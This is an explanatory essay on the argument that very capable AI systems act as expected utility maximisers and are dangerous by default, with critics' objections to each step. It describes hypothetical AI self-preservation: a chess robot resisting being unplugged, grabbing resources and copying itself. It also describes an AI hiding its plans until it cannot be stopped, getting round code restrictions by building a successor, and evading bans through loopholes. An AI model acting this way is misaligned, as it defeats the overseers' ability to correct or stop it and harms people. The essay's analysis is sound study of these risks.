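# Why expected utility maximisers are argued to be dangerous by default

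## What the argument claims and the ideas it rests on

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and much of philosophy, of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. An agent, which can be a person, a firm or a computer program, scores each possible outcome by how good it is, weights the scores by the outcomes' probabilities, and chooses the option with the highest average. Since about 2007, several writers on AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, have argued that very capable AI systems will behave like expected utility maximisers. They have also argued that a powerful maximiser will harm people unless somebody succeeds in giving it goals that protect them. They think this can happen without malice in the machine or misuse by its owners, because a capable enough agent will cause harm even when pursuing a goal that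 sounds harmless.

In outline the argument runs:

1. An agent whose preferences and beliefs do not fit together will sometimes give up things it values and get nothing in return, by its own standards.
2. A sufficiently capable agent will not do this, or at least not in any way that people could notice.
3. People can therefore describe such an agent as an expected utility maximiser: its choices look like those of something that always picks the option with the highest expected utility.
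4. The agent's goal will leave out much of what people value, unless somebody deliberately puts it in.
5. The option that scores highest on such a goal will tend to be an extreme one, at the expense of whatever the goal leaves out.
6. Almost any goal is easier to reach for an agent that survives and controls more resources, so the agent will try to survive and to get resources.
7. People use resources too, and they can interfere with the agent's plans. A powerful agent therefore harms them by default.

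In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute talk at a 2008 conference, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) made most of this argument using the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot's only goal is to play chess. It can't play while it is off, so it resists anyone who tries to unplug it. It also tries to steal resources and copy itself onto other machines, though nobody programmed it to do either.

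Steps 1 to 3 are decision theory, and steps 4 to 7 are about goals and the physical world. A reader can accept either group without the other.

### Preferences, lotteries and utility

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. Decision theorists use the word lottery for any list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, whether or not anybody is gambling. Booking a flight is a lottery, with a large chance of arriving and a small chance of a night in the airport. A sure thing is a lottery with a single outcome of probability 1. A utility function, u, gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. If a lottery L has outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its expected utility is

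EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose a concert-goer gives utility 0 to missing the concert, 0.6 to a balcony seat and 1 to a front-row seat. A friend offers either a balcony ticket or a fair coin toss that wins a front-row ticket on heads and nothing on tails. The balcony ticket has an expected utility of 0.6 and the toss has 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so an expected utility maximiser takes the balcony ticket. If the coin came up heads 60% of the time, the two offers would be equally good, and above 60% the toss would be the better choice. The 0.6 means only that the concert-goer finds a balcony seat exactly as good as a 60% chance of a front-row seat and a 40% chance of missing the concert.

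Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change the choice. For example, multiplying by 100 and adding 20 gives the three outcomes utilities of 20, 80 and 120. The balcony ticket then has 80 and the toss has an expected utility of 70, so the ticket is still preferred. In general, if v = au + b with a above zero, the expected value of v is a × EU(L) + b for every lottery L, because the probabilities add up to 1, so the lotteries stay in the same order. A nonlinear change can alter the choice even when it keeps the outcomes in order. Squaring 0, 0.6 and 1 lowers the balcony ticket to 0.36 but leaves the toss at 0.5, so the toss is now preferred. Utilities therefore show how the gaps between outcomes compare, but not absolute amounts. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017)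 concludes that it makes no sense to ask how much utility someone had scored by the end of their life, since adding a million to the total would not change any decision.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

None of this explains why an agent should have a utility function in the first place. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found four conditions on preferences, or axioms, that are exactly enough to guarantee one:

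- **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. *Example:* between a concert ticket and a dinner, the concert-goer has a favourite, or finds them so equal that one extra dollar on either side would settle it.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. *Example:* someone who likes the front row better than the balcony, and the balcony better than standing, likes the front row better than standing.
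- **Independence.** If the agent prefers A to B, it still does when the same chance of some third thing replaces part of each. *Example:* someone who prefers tea to coffee prefers an even chance of tea or water to an even chance of coffee or water.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. *Example:* someone who crosses a busy road to collect a hundred dollars accepts a tiny chance of death for a modest gain, so not even death counts as infinitely bad.

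By the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when EU(L) > EU(M). u is unique apart from the rescaling above.

For a finite list of outcomes, the proof is short and follows the same steps as the concert ticket example. The worst outcome gets utility 0 and the best gets 1. By continuity, every outcome in between is exactly as good as a gamble with some chance p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst, and p becomes its utility. By independence, each outcome in a lottery can be replaced with its equivalent gamble, so every lottery reduces to a single chance of the best outcome. For the concert-goer, an even chance of balcony or front row is as good as a 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8 chance of the front row. That 0.8 is the lottery's expected utility. Since a bigger chance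 of the best outcome is always better, ranking lotteries by expected utility gives the same order as ranking them by preference.

Real people break the axioms. In the Allais paradox, which Yudkowsky gives in a slightly adapted form, most subjects prefer a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, while most subjects in a separate group prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second implies that 0.5 × u($1m) < 0.45 × u($5m), and doubling both sides gives u($1m) < 0.9 × u($5m), which contradicts the first. No utility function fits both choices, even one that gives the extra $4 million very little value. The second pair of gambles is the first pair with a 50% chance of nothing mixed into each, so the two choices together violate the independence axiom.

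The theorem gives the conditions under which an agent can be described as a maximiser. It doesn't show that an agent that violates them loses money or anything else, and a separate argument has to show that a capable AI would meet them. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) said that an AI that has developed in some complicated way need not obey anybody's list of axioms, and that it is a much stronger argument to show that violating them harms the AI. He had in mind money pumps, which are series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own preferences.

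Von Neumann and Morgenstern also assumed the probabilities were known, as they are on a roulette wheel. Leonard Savage, and later Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, extended the theory to cases like a horse race, where the agent has to supply its own probabilities. In this debate, coherence therefore covers beliefs as well as preferences. An agent is coherent if a single utility function and a single set of probabilities can describe it.

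### Describing a maximiser and building one

An agent can be a maximiser without ever multiplying a utility by a probability, because the term describes its choices. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a hospital administrator, Robert, who has $100 million to spend and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If no other way of spending the money would save more lives, his spending must fit some consistent price per life, leaving aside options too large for the budget. He might accept every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and refuse every option above $600,000, with nothing on offer in between. An observer could say that he prices a life at $510,000 or, equally, at $590,000. Robert may find the idea of a price repugnant, and he chooses by moving money around until he cannot see how to save anyone else.

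The same standard applies to machines. Perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, so a very powerful AI may still be going in circles somewhere. But Yudkowsky argues that if people cannot spot the circles, it makes sense for them to think of the AI as coherent. Omohundro makes a stronger claim, that a self-improving system will come to represent its utility function explicitly, because it must make its present goals clear for later versions to serve them. Finding no utility function inside an advanced system would be evidence against Omohundro's prediction but not against Yudkowsky's claim.

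### Goals, and what "by default" means

The axioms restrict how an agent's preferences fit together, but not what they are for. An agent can satisfy all four whether it is devoted to world peace or to paperclips. The second half of the argument therefore relies on claims about goals.

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve a final goal. Omohundro (2013) argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* that most goals require physical and computational resources, and that more resources usually make better outcomes possible, so a system that maximises expected utility will develop subgoals about resources. Step 6 depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to share instrumental goals.

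Step 4 depends on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which he distinguishes from rationality in any richer sense. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. This indifference may be irrational, but the man could still be a superb planner. Bostrom allows some exceptions, such as a mind that badly wants to be stupid and can modify itself, which might not stay intelligent for long.

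The thesis is only about what is possible, so it does not establish step 4 on its own. An AI could have a goal that omits human welfare or one that includes it. To reach step 4, Bostrom adds that a superintelligence (a system far beyond human ability) that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi is no less possible than a benevolent one and "probably technically easier" to build. He offers little support for this claim, though the argument depends heavily on it.

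"By default" means unless someone deliberately and successfully gives the agent goals that protect what people value. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, similarly defined drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, applied the phrase to the whole argument in its *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014): by default, superintelligent agents would have incentives to acquire resources that humanity is using, and they would not automatically acquire a human sense of fairness, any more than a human lust for power. Because the claim is conditional, someone could accept all seven steps and still expect things to go well, if they were confident that the effort to give the agent such protective goals would succeed.

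### Origins

Von Neumann and Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944 and added the proof of their theorem in the second edition, in 1947. Omohundro applied their work to AI sixty years later, in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) and in his paper on drives the year after. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote the most quoted line, in a chapter for the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*: the AI feels neither hatred nor love for people, but they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Bostrom's 2012 paper stated the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses side by side. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) used them to outline an argument that the "default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow notes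 in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom never formulates that argument carefully and hedges most of his claims. Yudkowsky, by contrast, has since called the death of everyone on Earth the obvious result.

### Who disputes which step

Critics have disputed nearly every step of the argument. In *Artificial Intelligence*, their review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) advise readers to treat the arguments as meant to be plausible, not as proofs.

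Several objections concern the road from avoiding losses to maximising expected utility (steps 1 to 3):

- Elliott Thornley denies that capable agents must have complete preferences, without which no utility function can describe them.
- Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, examines what he calls a "surprisingly simple argument" for expecting maximisers, and finds the link between avoiding exploitation and maximising expected utility less direct than it looks.
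- *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's paper, makes the point that the theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become a maximiser.
- Bostrom himself doubts that the threat of exploitation forces an agent to iron out all its incoherent beliefs, since one that expects no cunning bookmakers, or that declines to bet, loses little by keeping some.
- Rohin Shah, whose objection appears in the research group AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, argues that coherence rules out no behaviour at all, because some utility function ranks any given history above every other.
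- Eric Drexler holds that people can build advanced AI without goals of the relevant kind, and should.

If these objections succeed, the second half of the argument can no longer rest on coherence, but it still has another support. Bales and colleagues report that Joseph Carlsmith expects AI systems with goals for a different reason: such systems are useful, so developers may build them on purpose, or training for complex tasks may produce them anyway.

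On goals (step 4), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for skill at planning but argue that to threaten humanity, an AI would need a richer intelligence that can reflect on its goals and revise them. Ben Goertzel objects that the goals of real systems will reflect human intentions and training, so the range of possible goals matters little. Steven Pinker argues that people design these machines and can design safe ones.

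Gallow disputes that most goals favour survival and acquiring resources (step 6), and finds that randomly chosen desires favour only one of the instrumental goals Bostrom lists, the agent's preservation of its own desires. Peter Salib argues that an AI might avoid self-improvement for fear of losing control over its improved successor. David Thorstad is unconvinced by the case for runaway self-improvement, one way an agent could become powerful enough to do harm on this scale (step 7).

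## Why capable agents are expected to maximise expected utility

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves open whether an agent loses anything by breaking the axioms. Omohundro and Yudkowsky, who made most of the case for steps 1 to 3, therefore argue that an agent that breaks them wastes things it wants, and that a capable agent will avoid this waste.

Omohundro bases his version of the argument on vulnerabilities, which he defines as anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit from the agent's own point of view. By resources he means space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), because every computation and physical action needs them. Yudkowsky uses the term "dominated strategy" for a course of action that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Both definitions use the agent's own values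 as the standard, so applying them doesn't require judging whether its goals are sensible.

### Going in circles

The simplest case is a circular preference. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky imagines a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to get a slice of mushroom.

1. The cook offers pineapple instead, for a penny. The diner prefers pineapple and pays.
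2. Before the slice arrives, the cook offers onion in place of pineapple, at no charge. The diner prefers onion and accepts.
3. The cook offers mushroom in place of onion, again free. The diner prefers mushroom and accepts.

The diner now has the original mushroom slice and one penny less. If they had refused all three offers, they would have the same slice and still have the penny. This is a money pump, and the cook can repeat it for as long as the diner has pennies.

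The money pump works only if the diner holds at least one preference strongly enough to pay a penny to satisfy it. The diner must also want to keep the penny, but Yudkowsky points out that the penny can stand for the time spent swapping slices, which is lost even if nobody profits. The argument also assumes that the diner cares about pizza and money and not about the swapping itself. Critics emphasise this assumption because any behaviour fits some utility function.

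### Consistent rates of exchange

Avoiding circles gives an agent a ranking, but a utility function also needs amounts. Yudkowsky gets these from a story about fruit, in which Alice makes three trades:

| | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Alice starts with | 8 | 1 |
| She gives 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| She gives 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
| She gives 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

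She has lost three apples and gained nothing. If she values apples at all, she would have been better off not trading, however much she likes oranges. She bought two oranges at four apples each, then sold one for two apples and the other for three, and no single value for an orange makes sense of all three trades.

Consistent values prevent this, with any number of fruits. Suppose someone values an orange at 2 apples, a plum at 0.5 and a strawberry at 0.1. They will trade four strawberries (worth 0.4 apples) for a plum (worth 0.5), but not 40 strawberries (worth 4) for an orange and an apple (worth 3 together). Yudkowsky claims that, in general, if no such list of values fits a person's trades, they could have rearranged the trades and ended up with more fruit. Once everything has a value in apples, an abstract unit can replace the apple, and the values are then utilities.

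The example of Robert, the hospital administrator, shows the same thing happening without a trading partner. Yudkowsky took Robert from a psychology experiment published in 2000, in which most subjects were angry with him for even considering whether to spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old. In Yudkowsky's version, Robert wants to save as many lives as he can with his $100 million. The transplant would save one life, while a $100,000 dialysis machine would save three.

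Suppose the hospital could use ten more of these machines, and Robert refuses them but pays for the transplant. Spending the transplant's $1 million on the machines would save 30 people instead of one, so he is not saving as many lives as possible. The same test applies to any two options, at least when they are small enough to swap. If no swap would save more people, then no life he pays for costs more than a life he declines to pay for, so a single price per life can describe all his choices. Robert values money only because he could spend it on another patient.

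Robert may also care more about some patients than others. Suppose he moves money to save two ten-year-olds instead of eight seventy-year-olds. Six fewer people survive, which is no mistake if he values a child's life at five times an old person's. But suppose that elsewhere in the hospital he twice gives up one child to save two old people. Overall, he has then saved no extra children, and four more old people have died. The first choice makes sense only if he values a child at four or more old people, and the other two only if he values a child at two or fewer. He can avoid this loss by using the same ratio throughout the hospital, whether he values a child at five old people or at one.

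Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, applies this reasoning to the parts of a machine. Two programs share a fixed amount of memory, and each runs faster with more of it, though the gains diminish. If a little extra memory would help one program more than the other, moving some to that program shortens the total running time. At the best division, both would gain equally from a little more. Omohundro extends this to processors, learning time and every other resource that a system divides among its parts. A program that kept improving itself would end up valuing memory consistently across its parts, as Robert does with lives.

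### Probabilities and bets

Some gambles are easy to judge without probabilities. At the fruit prices above, an offer to trade one apple for an orange on heads or three plums on tails is worth taking however biased the coin is, because the orange is worth 2 apples and the three plums are worth 1.5. For most gambles, the agent has to decide how much weight to give each outcome. The classic argument that these weights must behave like probabilities is that otherwise the agent would accept, one by one, the bets in a Dutch book, which together lose money whatever happens.

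Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and another pays $1 if it lands tails. An agent that gives heads a 60% chance and tails a 70% chance will pay $0.60 for the first ticket and $0.70 for the second. It has then spent $1.30, and exactly one ticket will pay, so it loses $0.30 however the coin lands. An agent can also lose money if its prices are too low. If it sells the tickets for $0.40 and $0.50, it collects $0.90 and has to pay out $1, so it loses $0.10. Only prices that add up to $1 avoid both losses.

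Similar bets support the other rules of probability. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, recast here as a rained-off match, an agent prices three kinds of ticket, each of which pays $1 if it wins:

- a ticket on rain, at $0.60;
- a ticket on cancellation if it rains, at $0.70, with a refund if it stays dry;
- a ticket on rain and cancellation together, at $0.20.

The chance of both should be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the last price is too low. A bookmaker sells the agent ten rain tickets and ten refundable tickets, and buys ten tickets on both from the agent.

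| | Rain tickets | Refundable tickets | Tickets on both | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | −$6 | $0 | +$2 | −$4 |
| Rain, match goes ahead | +$4 | −$7 | +$2 | −$1 |
| Rain, no match | +$4 | +$3 | −$8 | −$1 |

Yudkowsky grants that the set-up is odd, because no sensible bookmaker buys and sells at the same price, and a stranger who is eager to bet may know something the agent doesn't. He treats Dutch books as shorthand for a longer story that assumes only that the agent prefers more apples to fewer. In that story, the agent that assigns 60% to heads and 70% to tails swaps an apple for a gamble that pays 0.8 apples whether the coin lands heads or tails, because it values the gamble at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples.

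An appendix to Omohundro's 2007 paper combines the arguments about circular preferences and bets into a single proof, which the mathematician Warren Smith summarises in *Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral behavior from unexploitability* (2008). An agent with circular preferences loses resources each time it trades around the circle, so an agent without vulnerabilities must have a consistent ranking. Suppose an agent with a consistent ranking overprices a lottery. It values one prize at $10 and another at nothing, but will pay $6 for an even chance of either. A bookmaker sells it the lottery for $6, tosses the coin, and buys back whatever the agent wins at the agent's own price, which is $5 on average. After enough rounds the bookmaker is almost certain to be ahead. If the agent prices the lottery too low, the bookmaker reverses the trades. An expected utility maximiser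 is safe from an endless loop of losing trades because it accepts no trade that lowers its expected utility.

Smith admires the proof because it needs hardly any axioms beyond the wish not to be "ridiculously exploitable", but he notes that it also assumes something like money and an agent willing to pay to reach better states. This is a strong assumption, because an agent that can put a price on everything already has complete preferences, and Thornley denies that capable agents must have them. Using money also complicates the argument when agents care about risk. People who buy insurance pay more than they get back on average, which isn't an error under expected utility theory. The bookmaker's trick therefore exposes a mistake only when the sums are small enough for each dollar to be worth about the same to the agent.

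### The Allais switch and Wald's theorem

Yudkowsky uses the Allais choices to show why an agent should multiply utilities by probabilities instead of giving extra weight to certainty. One person might have both of the popular preferences, for the sure $1 million in the first pair and for the 45% chance of $5 million in the second.

Yudkowsky shows this person a switch, which is set to A, and says that he will toss a coin in one minute. The person gets nothing if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, they get $1 million if the switch is at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million if it is at B. Before the toss, A therefore gives a 50% chance of $1 million and B gives a 45% chance of $5 million. The person prefers B and pays a penny to move the switch to B. The coin lands tails. A now guarantees $1 million, so the person pays another penny to move the switch back to A.

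They have spent two pennies to leave the switch where it was. If the coin had landed heads, they would have wasted one. Never touching the switch is better in both cases. Someone who foresaw the second payment could save both pennies by leaving the switch alone, but they would have to pass up the option they prefer before the toss. The money pump only works on people who don't look ahead, but even those who do can't act on both preferences.

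Yudkowsky concedes that the pleasure of feeling certain can be worth something, and that this doesn't fit expected utility theory, in which probabilities only weight the utilities. But he thinks it is a poor reason to choose when the stakes are high, because a person could lose most of the benefit of the money for a minute of comfort. The gamble on $5 million is the better choice in both cases if another $4 million would improve someone's life by more than a ninth as much as the first million, and the $1 million is better in both if the improvement would be smaller than that.

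None of these stories is a theorem, and Yudkowsky calls them intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist. He points to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the real argument, but admits he can't reduce it to a simple demonstration. *Coherence theorems*, a page on Arbital, the explanatory website for which Yudkowsky wrote his essay, states the theorem in words. It starts with a set of possible worlds, a utility for each outcome, and an agent whose observations rule out some of the worlds. A strategy lists what the agent will do after each observation. According to the theorem, an agent could have reached any undominated strategy by starting with a consistent set of probabilities for the worlds and updating them by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence.

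A small example shows why this is plausible. A patient has one of two infections, and a doctor has three drugs, with these utilities:

| | Infection 1 | Infection 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 10 | 0 |
| Drug Y | 0 | 10 |
| Broad drug | 6 | 6 |

None of the drugs is dominated, and each is the best choice for some probability that a doctor might give infection 1. The broad drug is best between 40% and 60%, drug X above that range and drug Y below it. If the broad drug scored only 4 for each infection, no probability could justify prescribing it, since X or Y would always have an expected utility of at least 5. It would also be dominated, because a doctor who tossed a coin between X and Y would average 5 whichever infection the patient had. More generally, the choices that no probability can justify are those that another option, or a random mix of options, would beat in every case.

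However, the theorem takes the utilities in the table as given, so it derives an agent's probabilities but not its utility function, which has to come from arguments like the one about fruit. It also values the coin toss at its average utility, which assumes the expected utility rule wherever the chances are known. And the probabilities it derives don't have to be accurate. For example, a doctor who is wrongly certain of infection 1 and prescribes drug X has an undominated strategy.

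Yudkowsky relies more on the number of these theorems than on any one of them. Another is Cox's theorem, which says that a reasoner's degrees of belief can be translated into ordinary probabilities if it reaches the same view whichever of two pieces of evidence comes first and meets some further conditions. Yudkowsky argues that no comparable family of theorems supports any rival to expected utility. The point has some force, but the theorems make different assumptions, and each assumes part of what the argument needs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume known probabilities, Wald assumes utilities, and Dutch book arguments assume an agent that will name a price for any bet.

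### From costly to rare

Even if incoherence always makes an agent worse off, people live with it all their lives. Defenders of the argument have three reasons to think that capable AI systems won't: the systems will correct their own incoherence, training or competition will remove it, or people will be unable to spot whatever remains.

Omohundro expects self-improving AIs to become expected utility maximisers because they will have reason to repair their own flaws. Natural selection, he argues, removes only the mistakes that currently reduce how many offspring animals have. He gives the example of a bird that took its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival, flew at it for hours and came back every day for a month. Evolution would cure this habit only in a place full of shiny bumpers. A self-improving AI, by contrast, could fix flaws before they cause harm. Almost any goal gives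 a system a reason to improve itself, since an improvement makes everything it does afterwards more effective. To do this safely, it has to study its own design, where it can find vulnerabilities that nobody has yet exploited. It then has an incentive to remove them all, or at least those that don't take too many resources to remove. Omohundro doubts that programmers could prevent this by denying the system access to its own code, since it could build a second system with the improved design.

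AI Impacts lists what else has to be true for self-repair to happen:

- The system can detect the inconsistency, which may be hard to see if it lies in the relations among all its preferences.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough to be worth its attention.
- It treats the loss as a reason to change. It could instead conclude that losing the money was fine, since it approved of every trade.
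- It is able to alter its own preferences.

AI Impacts concludes that some pressure towards coherence exists but may often be too weak to matter. For example, the pizza diner has little reason to change their preferences if no cook ever exploits them.

Training and competition could remove waste even from a system that never examines itself. People who build systems for important tasks also have reasons to make them consistent. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, gives the example of Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system. Each interception uses two missiles at $50,000 each, while the incoming rocket may have cost a few hundred dollars and may be about to land in an empty field. The controller has to weigh the expected harm against the cost of firing, and choose among rockets when several arrive at once. Inconsistent weights would waste interceptors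 and could lead to deaths, so the designers have a strong motive to make the system maximise an expected utility. This is good evidence that engineers will want coherence within a task, but it doesn't show that a general-purpose system will be coherent across everything it does.

Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* argues more broadly that if the process producing an advanced agent is strong and general enough to weed out behaviour that is plainly worse than some easily computed alternative, it will also weed out any incoherence simple enough for people to predict. Rivals also put pressure on agents to be coherent, since they can profit by finding an agent's inconsistencies and betting against them. But Omohundro accepts that markets, like evolution, act only on the weaknesses that competitors are exploiting at the time.

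Smith's examples suggest that even exploitable incoherence can last. Some orchids have flowers shaped like female wasps, and male wasps still try to mate with them. Smith expects competition to eliminate countries whose decisions fit no utility function. Yet by his own analysis, the usual voting systems leave a society exploitable, because one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. Countries with such systems have not died out. Plenty of incoherence seems to survive competition when exploiting it is difficult or the losses are small.

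The remaining reason, from Yudkowsky, is that people can't spot where a much smarter agent is going in circles. To predict where a strong chess program will blunder, someone would have to see something on the board that the program misses. Likewise, to predict where a much smarter agent will waste its resources, people would have to understand its situation better than it does. They should therefore expect it to look coherent to them. This is the weakest of the claims about the agent, and it still depends on training or self-repair having removed the failures that people can see. A system that is brilliant at physics but visibly inconsistent about money would not be a counterexample, because the argument would not yet apply to it.

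### What the defenders concede

No real machine can be exactly coherent. Omohundro considers an agent that acts over N time steps, with S possible sensations and A possible actions at each. A straightforward calculation of the best action takes on the order of N × Sᴺ × Aᴺ operations. If N, S and A are all ten, that is 10²¹ operations, which would take about 30,000 years at a billion per second. An eleventh time step would make the calculation 110 times longer.

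Real systems therefore have to approximate expected utility maximisation. Omohundro studies what he calls rationally shaped systems, which come as close to this ideal as their computing power allows. With very little power, the best design is a fixed response to each stimulus. With more power, it becomes worthwhile for the system to learn, then to deliberate, and eventually to reason about its own reasoning. It should stop deliberating once acting has a higher expected utility than further thought. Omohundro expects powerful systems to be close enough to the ideal for his warnings to hold, but how close they come depends on the system and the task.

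Defenders also accept that their theorems describe an agent's choices, not the mechanism that produces them, and that coherence doesn't determine what an agent values. There are six possible strict rankings of three pizza toppings, and each protects the diner equally well from being exploited by the cook. Similarly, Robert could satisfy the theorems without caring about his patients. Yudkowsky also distinguishes expected utility from utilitarianism, the ethical view that everyone's welfare counts equally.

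## Why maximising an incomplete goal leads to extreme outcomes

Coherence doesn't determine an agent's goal, so the danger of a maximiser depends on what its goal leaves out. According to step 5 of the argument, the option that scores highest on an incomplete goal tends to be extreme. Yudkowsky's *Edge instantiation* (2016) describes someone who has an ordinary outcome in mind and writes a scoring rule that seems to reward it. But the highest possible score lies at an edge of the range of solutions, where the result is a bizarre version of what the person wanted, or isn't what they wanted at all.

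Yudkowsky's main example is a suggestion by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who proposed training AIs on pictures of smiling people and giving them the goal of making humans smile. Hibbard hoped that this would make people happy. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful AI would instead fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. If the AI counts anything that looks like a smiling face and has a fixed amount of matter, it can double the number of faces by halving the matter in each. Although its goal doesn't specify a size, maximising the number of faces therefore leads it to make them as small as it can while they still count.

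The vagueness of the word "smile" is a bigger problem when an AI is a maximiser. An AI that picked at random among the things that count as smiles might often pick an ordinary one, but a maximiser picks whichever scores highest, which is rarely an ordinary smile.

Edge instantiation is a special case of what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, in which an AI achieves its stated goal in a way that its programmers did not foresee and would hate. The philosopher John Danaher recounts Bostrom's version of the smile example in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The AI paralyses people's faces into permanent smiles. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. Bostrom expects such an AI to know that the programmers meant something else. But its goal is to produce smiles, so it would use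 this knowledge only to pursue that goal, for example by hiding its plans until nobody could stop it.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to this part of Bostrom's book, suggests that programmers could ask for ten paperclips "without killing people or otherwise disturbing or destroying the world", and argues that an AI able to understand "make 10 paperclips" should understand that condition too. This is probably right, but an AI can understand a condition without having it as part of its goal. The condition also covers far more of the world than the paperclips do. Making even one paperclip disturbs something, so the AI would also have to share people's sense of which disturbances matter.

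### Filling a cauldron

In the Disney film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and it floods the room. Yudkowsky uses the story to show why simple fixes fail, as does Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk he gave as head of MIRI. Imagine that the broom is a machine that looks for actions with a high expected score, and that four buckets are enough to fill the cauldron. Its programmers try four goals in turn:

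1. **More water scores higher.** The machine floods the room, because 4,000 buckets score higher than four.
2. **The same goal, with a limit on weight.** The programmers forbid the machine to move more than 50 kilograms of material. It uses its 50 kilograms to build helpers, which build more helpers, and together they flood the room.
3. **Pass or fail.** The score is 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, so extra water earns nothing. But the machine maximises its expected score, which is now the probability of passing. If four buckets give a 99.9% chance and an army of helpers raises it to 99.99%, the expected score goes up from 0.999 to 0.9999. Soares suggests what the machine might be guarding against: the cauldron could have a leak, or "full" could mean slightly above the brim.
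4. **Good enough.** The machine accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. Filling the cauldron and stopping would pass, but so would flooding the room.

The fourth rule is a form of satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. Whether it works depends on how the machine generates plans. If any stage of its search maximises something, that stage may select an extreme plan, which then passes the final test. For instance, the part of the program that generates plans might select the one that takes up the least disk space, which could be the flood. The easiest way to get a good enough result might also be to build a second machine that maximises.

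Bostrom argues that an AI with the goal of making a million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it keeps making more, or builds an enormous computer to check its count. He adds that if the programmers let it stop at 95% certainty, nothing guarantees that it will reach 95% in an ordinary way.

The third failure follows directly from what a maximiser is, as long as the extra effort takes away nothing the machine values. If each bucket after the fourth lowered its score by 0.001 points, a gain of 0.0009 would not justify adding even one. But the programmers would then have to define effort to include whatever the helpers do. *Superintelligence 12* mentions other preferences that make huge projects less attractive, such as short time horizons, aversion to risk and goals that take few resources to achieve. The fourth failure is less certain, because Yudkowsky and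 Soares show that a good-enough rule permits an extreme plan, but not that a typical satisficer would choose one.

### Why the patches keep failing

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives a general reason to distrust this kind of repair. When programmers forbid the highest-scoring option, the next highest is often a close relative that narrowly escapes the ban. In its example, an AI with the goal of making people happy starts by telling jokes and taking out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin. The programmers penalise that, so it plans to use cocaine. They ban a list of drugs, so it sets out to invent one that isn't on the list. After further bans, it considers building a separate machine to administer heroin, then paying humans to do it, then advertising heroin so that people take it voluntarily. Once the programmers have blocked all of these,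 it goes back to taking out the rubbish. Later, when they can no longer edit its goal, it considers altering people's brains to produce their own opiates.

Companies do something similar when a government closes a tax loophole and they find another that barely satisfies the letter of the new law. Arbital lists three conditions for the pattern. The AI must be searching for whatever achieves its goal, the situation must be too complicated for people to list all the alternatives, and people must be unable to define exactly what they value in it. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second condition, because a programmer who forbids a move to the centre can check that no other square works in almost the same way. Chess doesn't meet the third. Nobody can list all the good moves, but a program has an exact definition of checkmate, so nobody has to keep patching the definition of winning.

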